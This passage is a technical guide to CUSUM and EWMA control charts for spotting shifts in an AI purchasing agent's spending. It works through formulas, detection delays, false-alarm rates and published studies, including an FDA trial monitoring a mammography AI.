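Adding a lower sum to the upper one, both with k = 0.5 and h = 5, shortens the wait for a false alarm from about 940 transactions to about 470. Raising h to about 5.7 brings the wait back to about 940 and increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only from about 10 transactions to 12. The lower sum is often worth that small extra delay, because a fall in the average amount could mean that the agent has started splitting orders or buying inferior substitutes, and a fall in relative prices could mean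 that the reference prices are out of date.

An alarm on the upper sum doesn't always mean that the average has risen. If purchases became more scattered around the same mean, high values would push the sum up, while the reset would limit the effect of low ones. Doubling the standard deviation would cut the average wait for an alarm at k = 0.5 and h = 5 from about 940 transactions to about 27, according to another rule that Bourazas gives. ISO lists a stable standard deviation as one of the method's important assumptions and recommends checking it before setting up the chart.

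Starting the sum above zero gives it a head start, also called a fast initial response. This is useful when a fault may be present from the first transaction, for instance after the owner has switched to a new agent or tried to correct an old one. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026), documentation for a statistics program, credits the analysis to Lucas and Crosier (1982), who found that a head start speeds up the response to an initial fault and has little effect when there is none.

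A common starting value for the sum is h/2, or 2.5 in the textbook chart. If spending is normal, the sum loses about 0.5 per transaction and usually returns to zero within a handful of transactions. The mean wait for a false alarm drops only from about 940 transactions to about 900. If a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, the mean delay drops from about 10 transactions to between 6 and 7. The owner needs a baseline from elsewhere, such as market prices, because one taken from the faulty agent's purchases would include the fault.

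### Yes/no data and counts

The likelihood argument also works for data that don't follow a bell curve, but the allowance changes. To detect a drift towards one seller, the chart adds up the purchases' scores (1 for that seller, 0 for any other) without standardising them. For a rise in the seller's share from p₀ to p₁, the allowance is:

k = ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

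For a rise from 20% to 25%, k is about 0.224. Each purchase from the tracked seller adds 0.776 to the sum, and each purchase from any other seller subtracts 0.224. On average, the sum therefore falls by 0.024 per purchase at the old share and rises by 0.026 at the new one.

The owner can get a rough decision limit by dividing these averages by the scores' standard deviation of 0.4 and then using Siegmund's formula. With a limit of about 7.4 on the original scale, the chart gives a false alarm roughly every 1,000 purchases and detects the rise after about 190. Bourazas cautions that the sum can take only certain values when the data are discrete, so the owner may not be able to match a chosen false-alarm rate exactly.

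For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the allowance is (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀), where λ₀ and λ₁ are the old and new average counts. An owner looking for a 5% rise from 3.33 purchases a day would subtract about 3.42 from each day's count.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No chart is the fastest for every starting time of a shift, so calling one the best requires a criterion. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged each method by its worst case. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes his measure as the longest average delay "guaranteed regardless of the behaviour" of the data before the change. He compared all methods whose mean wait for a false alarm is at least γ. As γ grows without limit, the ratio of the CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest one possible approaches 1.

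Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved an exact version of this result. For any γ above 1, no method with a mean false-alarm wait of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM with a mean wait of γ. A CUSUM's expected delay is longest when the sum is at zero just before the shift. Siegmund's formula assumes the sum starts at zero, so it gives the worst-case average delay.

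Both proofs assume that transactions are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later extensions to dependent data, but these hold only in the limit of very rare false alarms. An agent's purchases are unlikely to fully meet these assumptions, and the owner rarely knows the size of the shift in advance. The theorem gives no guarantee for a chart tuned to a shift of 1 when the actual shift is 0.1.

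The theorem says that the CUSUM with k = δ/2 has the shortest worst-case delay of all charts with the same false-alarm wait. Bourazas's summary omits the worst-case condition, which makes the claim too strong. When a shift is present from the first transaction, a chart with a head start detects it faster at almost the same false-alarm rate.

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls the worst-case criterion overly pessimistic because it assumes both the worst starting time for the shift and the worst earlier history. In 1985, the statistician Moshe Pollak proposed keeping the worst starting time but averaging over the histories in which no false alarm has occurred. Nobody had found an exactly optimal method under his criterion by 2011. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the CUSUM is optimal under it in the limit of rare false alarms, so the choice of criterion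 makes little difference to an owner who wants few false alarms.

### A trial on a mammography AI

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested the textbook settings on the daily performance of an AI system. The researchers ran the winning model from a breast-cancer detection contest on mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer. They tracked its specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that it correctly classified as negative.

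Each simulated run had 60 days of 100 original exams, followed by 60 days in which a filter removed noise from the images. The filter raised the mean specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. Daily specificity had a standard deviation of 0.025, so the shift was about 1.56 standard deviations. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times, using a two-sided CUSUM and a different random selection of exams each time.

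| k | h | Mean delay (days) | Mean time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | no false alarms |

The delays look short partly because each point on the chart averages 100 exams. Averaging divides the standard deviation by about ten, so the shift was about 0.16 standard deviations per exam, and a delay of 4.1 days means about 410 exams. The delays were about a day shorter than theory predicted, probably because the researchers scored an alarm on the first changed day as a delay of 0, while that day counts as 1 in an average run length.

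The false-alarm figures are less certain. No run had more than 60 days before the change, so the figure of 14,979 days is based on about four false alarms in the whole experiment. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's formula predicts a false alarm about every 470 days, roughly half the observed wait. Reusing exams may explain part of the gap. Each run needed 12,000 of the 12,800 available exams, so a day with unusually many errors left fewer errors for the other days, and chance deviations tended to cancel out.

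In a second experiment, on simulated bell-curve data, Prathapan and colleagues lowered the mean by 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4 and an allowance of k = 0.6, which equals the whole shift instead of half of it, the mean delay was 26.5 days. By Siegmund's formula, halving k to 0.3 and raising h to keep the same false-alarm rate would have cut the delay by about a fifth. With h = 5 and an even larger allowance of k = 1, the mean delay was 424 days.

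The third experiment monitored a small classifier's daily score for telling two groups apart, again with a drop of 0.6 standard deviations. The delays were within about 10% of the values calculated for a bell curve, but false alarms were mostly far more frequent than in the second experiment. With k = 1 and h = 4, they came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197. The most extreme daily scores probably didn't follow a bell curve, and extreme scores affect false alarms much more than delays.

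## Running an EWMA chart, and choosing between the two

A CUSUM detects slight overspending quickly, but its value is hard to interpret. A sum of 4.8 means that an alarm is close, but it doesn't measure how much prices have risen. An EWMA chart detects small shifts about as fast, and it plots a running average that the owner can read as an estimate of what the agent has been paying lately.

### The running average and its limits

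After each transaction, the chart combines the new standardised value x with the previous average:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

The average z starts at zero, the baseline mean. The smoothing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and each transaction moves the average a fraction λ of the way towards its own value. With λ = 0.2, a purchase with x = 1.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7.

The chart signals when z goes outside these limits, where n is the number of transactions so far:

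± L × √( [λ / (2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2n)] )

The square root is the standard deviation of z when transactions are independent and nothing has changed, and L is the number of those standard deviations between zero and each limit. As n grows, the last bracket approaches 1, which leaves the long-run limits:

± L × √( λ / (2 − λ) )

Many charts use the long-run limits from the first transaction onward because fixed lines are simpler. With λ = 0.2, this hardly matters after ten transactions. With λ = 0.02, the standard deviation of z after ten transactions is only 58% of its long-run value, so the fixed limits are much too wide at first and stay noticeably too wide for most of the first 80 transactions.

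Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, use the fixed limits and make up for the slow start with a head start like the one for a CUSUM. They run two averages, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. With λ = 0.05, if a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, this cuts the delay in detecting it from 11.4 transactions to 6.9. It also shortens the mean wait for a false alarm from 500 transactions to 434.

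We can test the EWMA on the 11 purchases from the CUSUM example. Lucas and Saccucci give λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856 as the settings that match the false-alarm rate of a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. These settings give a long-run limit of 0.76. The average reaches 0.71 on the ninth purchase, 0.75 on the tenth and 0.85 on the eleventh, so the EWMA signals on the eleventh purchase, as the CUSUM did. The exact limit after ten purchases is 0.74, so using it would have raised the alarm one purchase earlier.

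### How long a memory to give it

The weight of a transaction m steps back is λ(1 − λ)^m. The latest 1/λ transactions carry roughly two-thirds of the total weight, so the chart's memory is about 5 transactions at λ = 0.2 and about 50 at λ = 0.02. With λ = 1, only the latest transaction has any weight, and the chart is a Shewhart chart.

Detecting a small shift requires a long memory, meaning a small λ, because averaging over more transactions removes more of the ordinary variation. After a lasting shift of δ, z eventually settles around δ, whatever the value of λ. But the long-run standard deviation of z, √(λ/(2 − λ)), is 0.33 at λ = 0.2 and 0.10 at λ = 0.02. A shift of 0.1 therefore moves z by 0.3 of its own standard deviation at λ = 0.2, and by about one at λ = 0.02. The limits are usually between two and three standard deviations away, so even at λ = 0.02, random variation must carry z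 the rest of the way to trigger an alarm.

A chart with a longer memory responds more slowly. z covers half the distance to its new level in about three transactions at λ = 0.2, but takes 34 at λ = 0.02. The table gives mean delays that Lucas and Saccucci calculated for charts that average one false alarm every 500 transactions.

| Shift (standard deviations) | λ = 1 (Shewhart) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.03 |
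|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 150 | 106 | 84 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 42 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 55 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

L also has to change with λ. A false alarm every 500 transactions requires L = 2.96 at λ = 0.2 but only 2.44 at λ = 0.03. When λ is small, successive averages share most of their transactions, so they have fewer independent chances of crossing a limit by accident.

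An EWMA chart has no simple formula for the best λ for a chosen shift, unlike a CUSUM, where k = δ/2. Lucas and Saccucci recommend choosing the false-alarm rate and the shift, looking up the pair of λ and L with the shortest delay, and then checking how that chart performs for other shifts. For a false alarm every 1,000 transactions and a shift of 0.5, their table gives λ = 0.04 and L = 2.817, with a mean delay of about 34 transactions.

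These settings suit the 5% overspender when the owner has reference prices. The owner can skip the standardising and average ln(price paid / reference price) directly, multiplying the limits by the assumed standard deviation of 0.10. The long-run limits are then:

± 2.817 × √(0.04 / 1.96) × 0.10 ≈ ± 0.040

The chart signals when the agent's recent prices average about 4% above or below the reference. Before the overspending starts, this average stays within about 1.4% of the reference two-thirds of the time. Afterwards, it climbs towards 5% above the reference, getting halfway there in about 17 purchases.

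The average at the moment of an alarm can misstate the size of the rise. The alarm can't sound until the average passes 4%, so if the true rise is only 2%, the reading will be about double the true figure. After a sudden large rise, the reading will be too low because the average has not yet caught up.

### How the three charts compare

Lucas and Saccucci also compared an EWMA with a two-sided CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate. The Shewhart column below comes from the 1/p formula, with limits at ±3.07 to give the same false-alarm rate. All delays assume the shift is present from the first transaction.

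| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart, limits at ±3.07 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.133, L = 2.856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 465 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 349 | 139 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 189 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 | 52 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both charts with memory detect a shift of 0.5 at least five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and they take only half a transaction longer to detect a shift of 3. The two differ much less from each other, and by how much depends on their settings. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the same CUSUM with an EWMA that has λ = 0.2. For a shift of 0.5, it reports a delay of 40 for the EWMA, slightly worse than the CUSUM's 38.

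The EWMA's lead in the table at a shift of 0.25 also comes mostly from tuning, because Lucas and Saccucci designed both charts for a shift of 1. If the owner tunes both for 0.25 and accepts a false alarm every 500 transactions, the EWMA with λ = 0.03 takes 77 transactions to detect the shift and, by Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with k = 0.125 takes about 83. If the owner tunes both for 0.5 and accepts a false alarm every 1,000 transactions, the EWMA takes about 34 and the CUSUM about 36.

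Which chart detects a shift sooner can depend on when the shift begins. For a shift of 1 that starts after the charts have been running for a while, Lucas and Saccucci found that the CUSUM is slightly faster, taking 9.6 transactions on average against 9.8 for the EWMA. They conclude that there is little practical difference and that an owner who already uses one of the charts should keep it.

Smoothing the average a second or third time does not help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared these double and triple EWMAs with a plain one. The double and plain charts had roughly equal delays when the shift was present from the start, but the plain chart detected the shift sooner for every later starting time. Agents rarely go wrong on the first transaction, so the later starting times matter more.

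### Inertia, and an extra limit for large shifts

An EWMA has no reset, so low values from before a shift keep the average down after it. Suppose the agent has been buying during a sale and its average is 3% below the reference prices. If it then starts overpaying by 5%, the average needs about 12 purchases at λ = 0.04 to return to zero. Statisticians call this delay inertia. Because a CUSUM resets, its upper sum would have been at or near zero when the overpaying began. Khoo and Teh (2009), in *A study on the effects of trends due to inertia*, simulated both charts and found that inertia affected the EWMA but not the CUSUM.

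Lucas and Saccucci calculated the worst case, in which the average is at or near one limit when a shift begins in the other direction. They consider this highly unlikely. For the EWMA with λ = 0.133, the mean delay rises from 10.1 transactions to 13.3 for a shift of 1, and from 4.0 to 6.3 for a shift of 2. For a shift of 0.5 it rises only from 33.3 to 34.2, so inertia adds little delay when the shift is small.

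The EWMA's shorter delays in the table therefore don't contradict Moustakides's theorem, which is about worst-case delays. For a shift of 1, the CUSUM's worst-case delay is 10.4 transactions, compared with 13.3 for the EWMA.

Inertia is more troublesome when a large problem appears suddenly. With λ = 0.04 and L = 2.817, a single purchase has to lie 10 standard deviations above the mean to set off the alarm if the average is at zero, and nearly 20 if the average is at the lower limit. Those purchases are at 2.7 and 7.2 times the reference price. For a CUSUM tuned to the same shift and false-alarm rate, with k = 0.25 and h = 9.93, the most a purchase ever has to exceed the mean by is about 10 standard deviations, when the sum is at zero.

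The usual remedy is a combined chart, which signals if either the average crosses its own limits or the latest transaction crosses a Shewhart limit. Lucas and Saccucci recommend putting the Shewhart limit at 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations instead of the usual 3. If the EWMA alone gives a false alarm every 1,000 transactions, adding limits at ±4 would give one about every 940, and adding limits at ±3 would give one about every 270. With limits at ±4, any purchase at more than about 1.5 times its reference price would raise an alarm immediately.

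The extra limit rarely catches small shifts. After a shift of 0.5, only about one purchase in 4,300 would cross it. It also reacts to harmless one-off purchases, and Lucas and Saccucci advise against it where such outliers occasionally occur. Many owners add the same limit to a CUSUM.

### Which chart to use

Hawkins and Wu published a comparison of the two charts in 2014. *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters* (Zwetsloot and Woodall, 2017) reports that Hawkins and Wu concluded either chart can be faster, depending on the size of the shift.

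Later calculations support this. *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* searched for the best λ and L for each of several target shifts, then compared the resulting EWMA with the best CUSUM. The EWMA was faster for a target of 0.5 standard deviations, but the CUSUM was faster in most other cases, usually by a small margin. Srivastava and Wu, in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, studied charts with very rare false alarms and found the EWMA less efficient than the CUSUM. Their result favours the CUSUM for an owner who can investigate only a few alarms a year, although it doesn't establish that the difference would be noticeable at one false alarm per 1,000 purchases.

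The CUSUM is also easier to tune, and it can ignore shifts too small to matter. An owner might not care about overpaying by 1% but want to catch 5%. The allowance is then halfway between the two shifts:

k = (0.10 + 0.49) / 2 ≈ 0.29

The owner then sets h to give the chosen wait for an unwanted alarm when the agent overpays by 1%. In *Optimized control charts using indifference regions*, the CUSUM detected the target shift and larger ones faster than the EWMA whenever the design tolerated a small shift, but the smallest tolerated shift tested was 0.5.

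The main argument for the EWMA is that its reading stays in the original units. Someone who has never seen a control chart can understand "About 3% above reference prices lately." The EWMA also copes better than the CUSUM with data that don't follow a bell curve and with a baseline estimated from few purchases. Zwetsloot and Woodall simulated baselines of 50 and 100 observations and found that the wait for a false alarm varied less from one baseline to another on the EWMA than on the CUSUM. This was partly because the EWMA's waits were also shorter on average.

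An EWMA with a small λ and a separate limit for single large purchases therefore suits an owner who wants a readable running estimate. A CUSUM tuned to a specified shift is better for getting the fastest alarm at that shift. At a shift of 0.5, it may take a purchase or two longer on average than a well-tuned EWMA, but its worst-case delay is shorter, and the owner can set it up with one formula. The two also work well together if only the CUSUM raises alarms. An EWMA without limits adds no false alarms, and it gives the owner a percentage to look at when the CUSUM signals.

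## How many transactions detection takes

With one false alarm allowed per 10,000 transactions, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of half a standard deviation detects it after about 49 transactions on average. One tuned to a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 605. At the same false alarm rate, the agent that overspends by 5% is detected after about 51 purchases if the owner has reference prices, and after about 1,525 if the chart uses only the logarithms of the amounts.

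These numbers come from Siegmund's formula, which becomes simpler when the allowance is half the shift. Let I stand for δ²/2, the information per transaction, which is the average evidence (in log likelihood ratio) that one transaction adds once the shift has begun. Let u stand for δ × (h + 1.166). Then:

mean wait for a false alarm ≈ (e^u − u − 1) / I

mean detection delay ≈ (e^(−u) + u − 1) / I

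The owner chooses the average wait before a false alarm, solves the first equation for u, and substitutes u into the second to get the detection delay. For δ = 0.1, I is 0.005, so a wait of 10,000 transactions requires e^u − u − 1 = 50. That gives u ≈ 4.01, a decision limit of about 38.9 and a delay of about 605 transactions. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts and for two other false-alarm rates.

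| Shift (standard deviations) | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 | Per 10,000 | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 49 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 153 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 605 | 1,046 |
| 0.05 | 431 | 1,480 | 3,105 |
| 0.02 | 683 | 3,640 | 11,135 |

The formula is a good approximation. In *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) solved the underlying equations numerically. For one false alarm per 10,000 transactions, they found delays of 14.83 transactions at a shift of 1, 48.63 at 0.5 and 605.15 at 0.1.

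These are worst-case delays. If the shift begins long after the chart starts, the sum is often already above zero, and the mean delay at δ = 0.1 drops from 605 to 531.

A different method would not shorten the delay much. Moustakides and colleagues also tested the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the shift, while the CUSUM uses only the starting point with the strongest evidence. Theory shows it has the shortest possible average delay for shifts that begin in the distant future. At δ = 0.1, its delay for such shifts was 516 transactions, only 3% less than the CUSUM's, and its worst-case delay was 684.

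Individual detection delays vary widely around the mean. At δ = 0.1, the approximation behind Siegmund's formula gives a standard deviation of about 370 transactions, so a delay of 250 or 1,000 would be unremarkable. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated run in which a CUSUM detected a shift of 0.1 after only 51 values. Luck and the choice of decision limit can both produce a delay that short, so one example is a poor basis for an owner's planning.

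### Why halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay

After n transactions, a shift of δ adds about nδ to the total of the standardised values. Chance alone typically moves that total by √n. The shift stands out when nδ is several times √n, which means δ√n has to be large enough. If δ halves, n has to quadruple to keep δ√n the same, so the delay is roughly proportional to 1/δ².

The rule is only rough. In the column for one false alarm per 10,000 transactions, halving the shift from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the delay by 3.3, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies it by only 2.4. The multiplier falls because the chart gives an alarm about every 10,000 transactions even without a shift, so the delay can't exceed 10,000 however small the shift is.

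For very small shifts, the owner therefore learns almost nothing from the alarm. At δ = 0.01, Moustakides and colleagues found a mean delay of 4,713 transactions for a shift that begins long after the chart starts. An owner who ignored the data and investigated the agent every 10,000 transactions would find the shift after 5,000 on average.

### Why the textbook estimate is too high

Many texts give a shorter formula for the delay:

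delay ≈ ln(mean wait for a false alarm) / I

At δ = 0.1 and a wait of 10,000, this formula gives 9.21/0.005 ≈ 1,842 transactions, about three times the true figure. At δ = 1 it gives 18, compared with a true figure of 15. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses CUSUM charts to detect when a language model starts making things up, presents the same expression as a lower bound for any method. The bound is correct in the limit of very rare false alarms, but at ordinary false-alarm rates a CUSUM needs far fewer transactions to detect small shifts.

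The estimate goes wrong in two places. One is the link between the decision limit and the false-alarm rate. If b is the limit in units of log likelihood ratio, the mean wait for a false alarm is at least e^b. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives this bound from the facts that each climb from zero has at most an e^(−b) chance of reaching the limit and lasts at least one transaction. Both are true, but the resulting bound is very loose when the shift is small. At δ = 0.1, a limit of 3.9 is enough for a mean wait of 10,000 transactions, while the bound gives a limit of 9.2. An owner who set the limit at 9.2 would get one false alarm per 2.2 million transactions on average and wait about 1,665 transactions to detect a real shift.

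The other error is in how *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* treats the resets. Even after a shift, the sum sometimes drops below zero, and the reset raises it back to zero. The paper treats this increase as negligible compared with the limit. At δ = 0.1, however, it supplies about 0.98 of the 4.0 units needed to reach the limit, which shortens detection by nearly 200 transactions.

A better shortcut follows from Siegmund's formula if we drop the terms that are usually small:

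delay ≈ [ln(wait × I) − 1] / I

For a wait of 10,000, the approximation gives 49 transactions at δ = 0.5 and 582 at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.05 it gives 1,221, which is 18% too low, so the full formula is safer when wait × I is below about 50.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Once false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds about 2.3/I transactions to the delay, or about 18 at δ = 0.5 and 460 at δ = 0.1.

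For a shift of 0.5, reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 transactions to one per 100,000 raises the detection delay only from 31 transactions to 67. For a shift of 0.05, the same change raises the delay from 431 transactions to 3,105. But a chart that gives one false alarm per 1,000 transactions would often sound within 431 transactions even without a shift, so the shorter delay partly reflects alarms that the shift didn't cause.

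More than half of false alarms come sooner than the mean wait, because a few very long waits raise the mean. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a help page for a statistics add-in, reports a simulation in which the mean wait was set at 370 observations and the median was 255. By the same proportion, a chart with a mean wait of 10,000 transactions has about an even chance of a false alarm in the first 6,900. The spc package for R also calculates percentiles of the wait, according to its manual, Knoth's *Package 'spc'* (2024).

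### Purchases and coding runs

The three ways of recording the 5% overspending lead to very different detection delays. The table assumes the running example's standard deviations, 100 purchases a month, and one false alarm per 10,000 purchases, or about one every eight years.

| Measure | Shift (δ) | Mean delay | Time | Overspent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar amounts | 0.038 | 2,000 purchases | 20 months | $4,000 |
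| Logarithms | 0.049 | 1,525 purchases | 15 months | $3,050 |
| Price relative to a reference | 0.49 | 51 purchases | 15 days | $102 |

The row for dollar amounts is the least reliable, because the formula assumes a bell curve and dollar amounts are strongly skewed.

For coding agents, the owner can use measured variation, such as the standard deviation of 0.29 on the logarithmic scale among Smékal's repeated runs. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 runs would detect a 5% rise in cost after about 290 runs and a 10% rise after about 100. A run at maximum thinking effort typically cost $0.56, so the 5% rise would waste about $8 over those 290 runs.

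Both delays assume that the owner knows the normal cost of each job. If every run were a new job and the owner compared it with a single trial run of that job, the trial's own variation would raise the standard deviation by a factor of √2, to 0.41. Detecting the 5% rise would then take about 480 runs. The figures also come from only one model and five tasks, so an owner with a different agent should measure the spread again.

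Comparing two versions of an agent over a few runs is difficult for the same reason. Trivedi and Schmitt found that across ten repeats of a coding task, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, as expected if the natural logarithm of the count has a standard deviation of 0.29. They warn that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise. With ten runs of each version, a 10% rise shifts the difference between the two average logarithms by only 0.095, less than that difference's standard deviation of about 0.13.

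### From transactions to calendar time

Owners think about false alarms in years, so the number of transactions they will accept between false alarms depends on how often the agent buys. In five years, an agent that buys three things a week makes 780 purchases, while one that buys 1,000 things a day makes about 1.8 million. The next table gives the mean delay in detecting a 5% rise for each agent, assuming one false alarm in five years and independent purchases.

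| Purchases | Using logarithms | Using reference prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a week | 370 purchases (2.4 years) | 30 purchases (10 weeks) |
| 100 a month | 1,215 purchases (12 months) | 47 purchases (2 weeks) |
| 1,000 a day | 5,620 purchases (6 days) | 95 purchases (2 hours) |

Detecting a shift takes more purchases for the busy agent, because its chart must be stricter to give the same number of false alarms per year. The alarm still comes much sooner, because the number of purchases needed grows far more slowly than the agent's purchase rate.

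For the agent that buys three things a week, the chart of logarithms is nearly useless. Within 370 purchases, it would raise an alarm about 63% of the time if the overspending had begun and about 32% of the time if nothing had changed, so an alarm would only double the odds that the agent was overspending. An owner who kept no chart and audited the agent every five years would find the overspending after 390 purchases on average.

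With reference prices, the chart signals after about 30 purchases, and the chance of a false alarm in any stretch that short is under 4%.

### Money lost before the alarm

A large overcharge costs more per purchase but sets off the alarm sooner. The total overspent is the shift times the delay, measured in standard deviations of one purchase. The dollar column below uses the illustrative agent's standard deviation of $52.43. It assumes a chart of dollar amounts tuned to each shift, with one false alarm per 10,000 purchases.

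| Rise in the average purchase | Shift (δ) | Delay (purchases) | Total overspent (standard deviations) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131% | 1 | 15 | 15 | $790 |
| 66% | 0.5 | 49 | 25 | $1,290 |
| 13% | 0.1 | 605 | 61 | $3,170 |
| 6.6% | 0.05 | 1,480 | 74 | $3,880 |
| 3.9% | 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 | $4,020 |
| 1.3% | 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 | $2,960 |

The loss is largest, at about 77 standard deviations, for shifts near 0.03. The chart catches bigger shifts sooner, and smaller ones cost too little per purchase to add up to as much before the chart signals, which it eventually does even by chance. The 5% overspender, with a δ of 0.038, is close to this worst case. A seller could take the most before an alarm by overcharging about 4%.

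The largest loss is proportional to the standard deviation, so better measurement reduces it. With reference prices, the standard deviation is about $4 on a $40 purchase, and a steady overcharge of any size would cost at most about $310 on average before an alarm. The largest loss is also proportional to the square root of the number of purchases between false alarms. Accepting one false alarm per 1,000 purchases instead of one per 10,000 cuts the largest loss from about $4,000 to about $1,300.

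Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an investigation costs. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, minimise both the delay and the total cost per cycle, which includes losses while the process is faulty, searches after false alarms, repairs and measurements.

As a simplified example, suppose the illustrative agent starts overspending by 5% once every 2,400 purchases, or every two years. Suppose also that this costs $2 per purchase, and that an investigation costs $50 and always finds the overspending. With reference prices, the chart that minimizes the combined cost of overspending and false alarms gives a false alarm about every 7,000 purchases. That combined cost is about $115 per episode of overspending.

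With logarithms, the cheapest chart gives a false alarm about every 400 purchases and costs around $700 per episode. Auditing the agent every 350 purchases without a chart would cost about the same, so a scheduled audit is a serious alternative when δ is very small. Both totals depend on the assumed prices.

SigmaXL cites a 2019 recommendation by Woodall and Faltin to use a larger allowance, such as k = 0.9, so that the chart ignores small shifts of no practical importance. That suits a factory where parts half a standard deviation too long still fit, but in spending, a shift that is small in standard deviations can still be expensive. With k = 0.9 and SigmaXL's limit of 4.65, one side of the chart would take roughly 300 purchases to detect the 5% overspending, even with reference prices. A chart tuned to that shift would take fewer than 60 at a similar false-alarm rate.

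### Why a weekly significance test gives false alarms

An owner could instead collect a fixed number of purchases and test once whether their average is above the baseline. The size of the sample follows from two choices. A one-sided error of 5% means that the test wrongly reports a rise in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that it detects a real shift of the chosen size in 80% of cases. The number of transactions needed is:

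n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / δ]²

At δ = 0.1 the test needs about 620 transactions, close to the CUSUM's mean delay of 605. But this comparison makes the test look faster than it is, because the figure of 620 assumes that the whole sample comes after the shift. In practice nobody knows when a shift will start, so it will usually begin partway through a sample.

Suppose the owner tests consecutive blocks of 620 transactions. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each block, one occurs about every 12,400 transactions. If a shift starts at a random point within a block, the mean delay before detection is about 790 transactions. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes about 645 transactions, even in its worst case.

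The more serious problem is repetition. The 5% limit applies to a single test. If a busy agent supplies a fresh sample every week and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

The first false alarm comes after 20 weeks on average. Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5% for the whole year would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per test and a sample of about 1,550 transactions instead of 620. If the weekly samples overlap, the chance of a false alarm during the year is lower than 93% but can still be far above 5%. An owner who retests the entire record after every purchase is certain to see a "significant" rise or fall eventually, even if the agent never changes.

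A CUSUM avoids this because its false-alarm rate already accounts for checking after every transaction. Fixed-sample tests are still useful for a single planned comparison, such as between the month before an owner replaces the agent's model and the month after.

Mistakes in the test's formula also matter more when the test runs every week. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, examines the population stability index, a common measure of how far category shares have moved. One version of its significance test assumes the normal shares are known exactly, and another allows for estimating them from an earlier sample. With five categories and two samples of equal size, using the first version when the normal shares are estimated raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. In weekly use, that would mean a false alarm about every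 three weeks instead of every 20.

### When the record is too short

Many buyers and sellers never make as many transactions as these tables list. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, preprint, June 2026) uses 35,592 ratings from Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders scored one another from −10 to +10. Half of the accounts had received no more than two ratings.

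Butt replaced 20% of the accounts with simulated attackers and asked how well any method could identify them from their own ratings alone. He measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged accounts that are attackers. His "strategic" attackers behaved honestly 70% of the time, and about 70% of their ratings were positive, compared with 90% for honest accounts. With two ratings, the best possible F1 score against them was 0.451.

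We can reproduce that figure by flagging every account with at least one rating that isn't positive. This catches about 51% of the attackers but also flags 19% of honest accounts. Honest accounts outnumber attackers four to one, so about 60% of the flags are wrong. For comparison, flagging every account would score 0.333. Butt describes a stricter rule that flags an account only when it is more likely than not to be an attacker. With two ratings, that rule would require both to be bad and would score only about 0.16, so the published ceiling comes from the looser rule.

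The ceiling on a detector's score rises with the length of an account's record, from 0.573 with two ratings to 0.723 with seven and 0.883 with 19, averaged over eight types of attack. These ceilings are estimates, since Butt's own detector scored slightly above the ceiling for accounts with a single rating.

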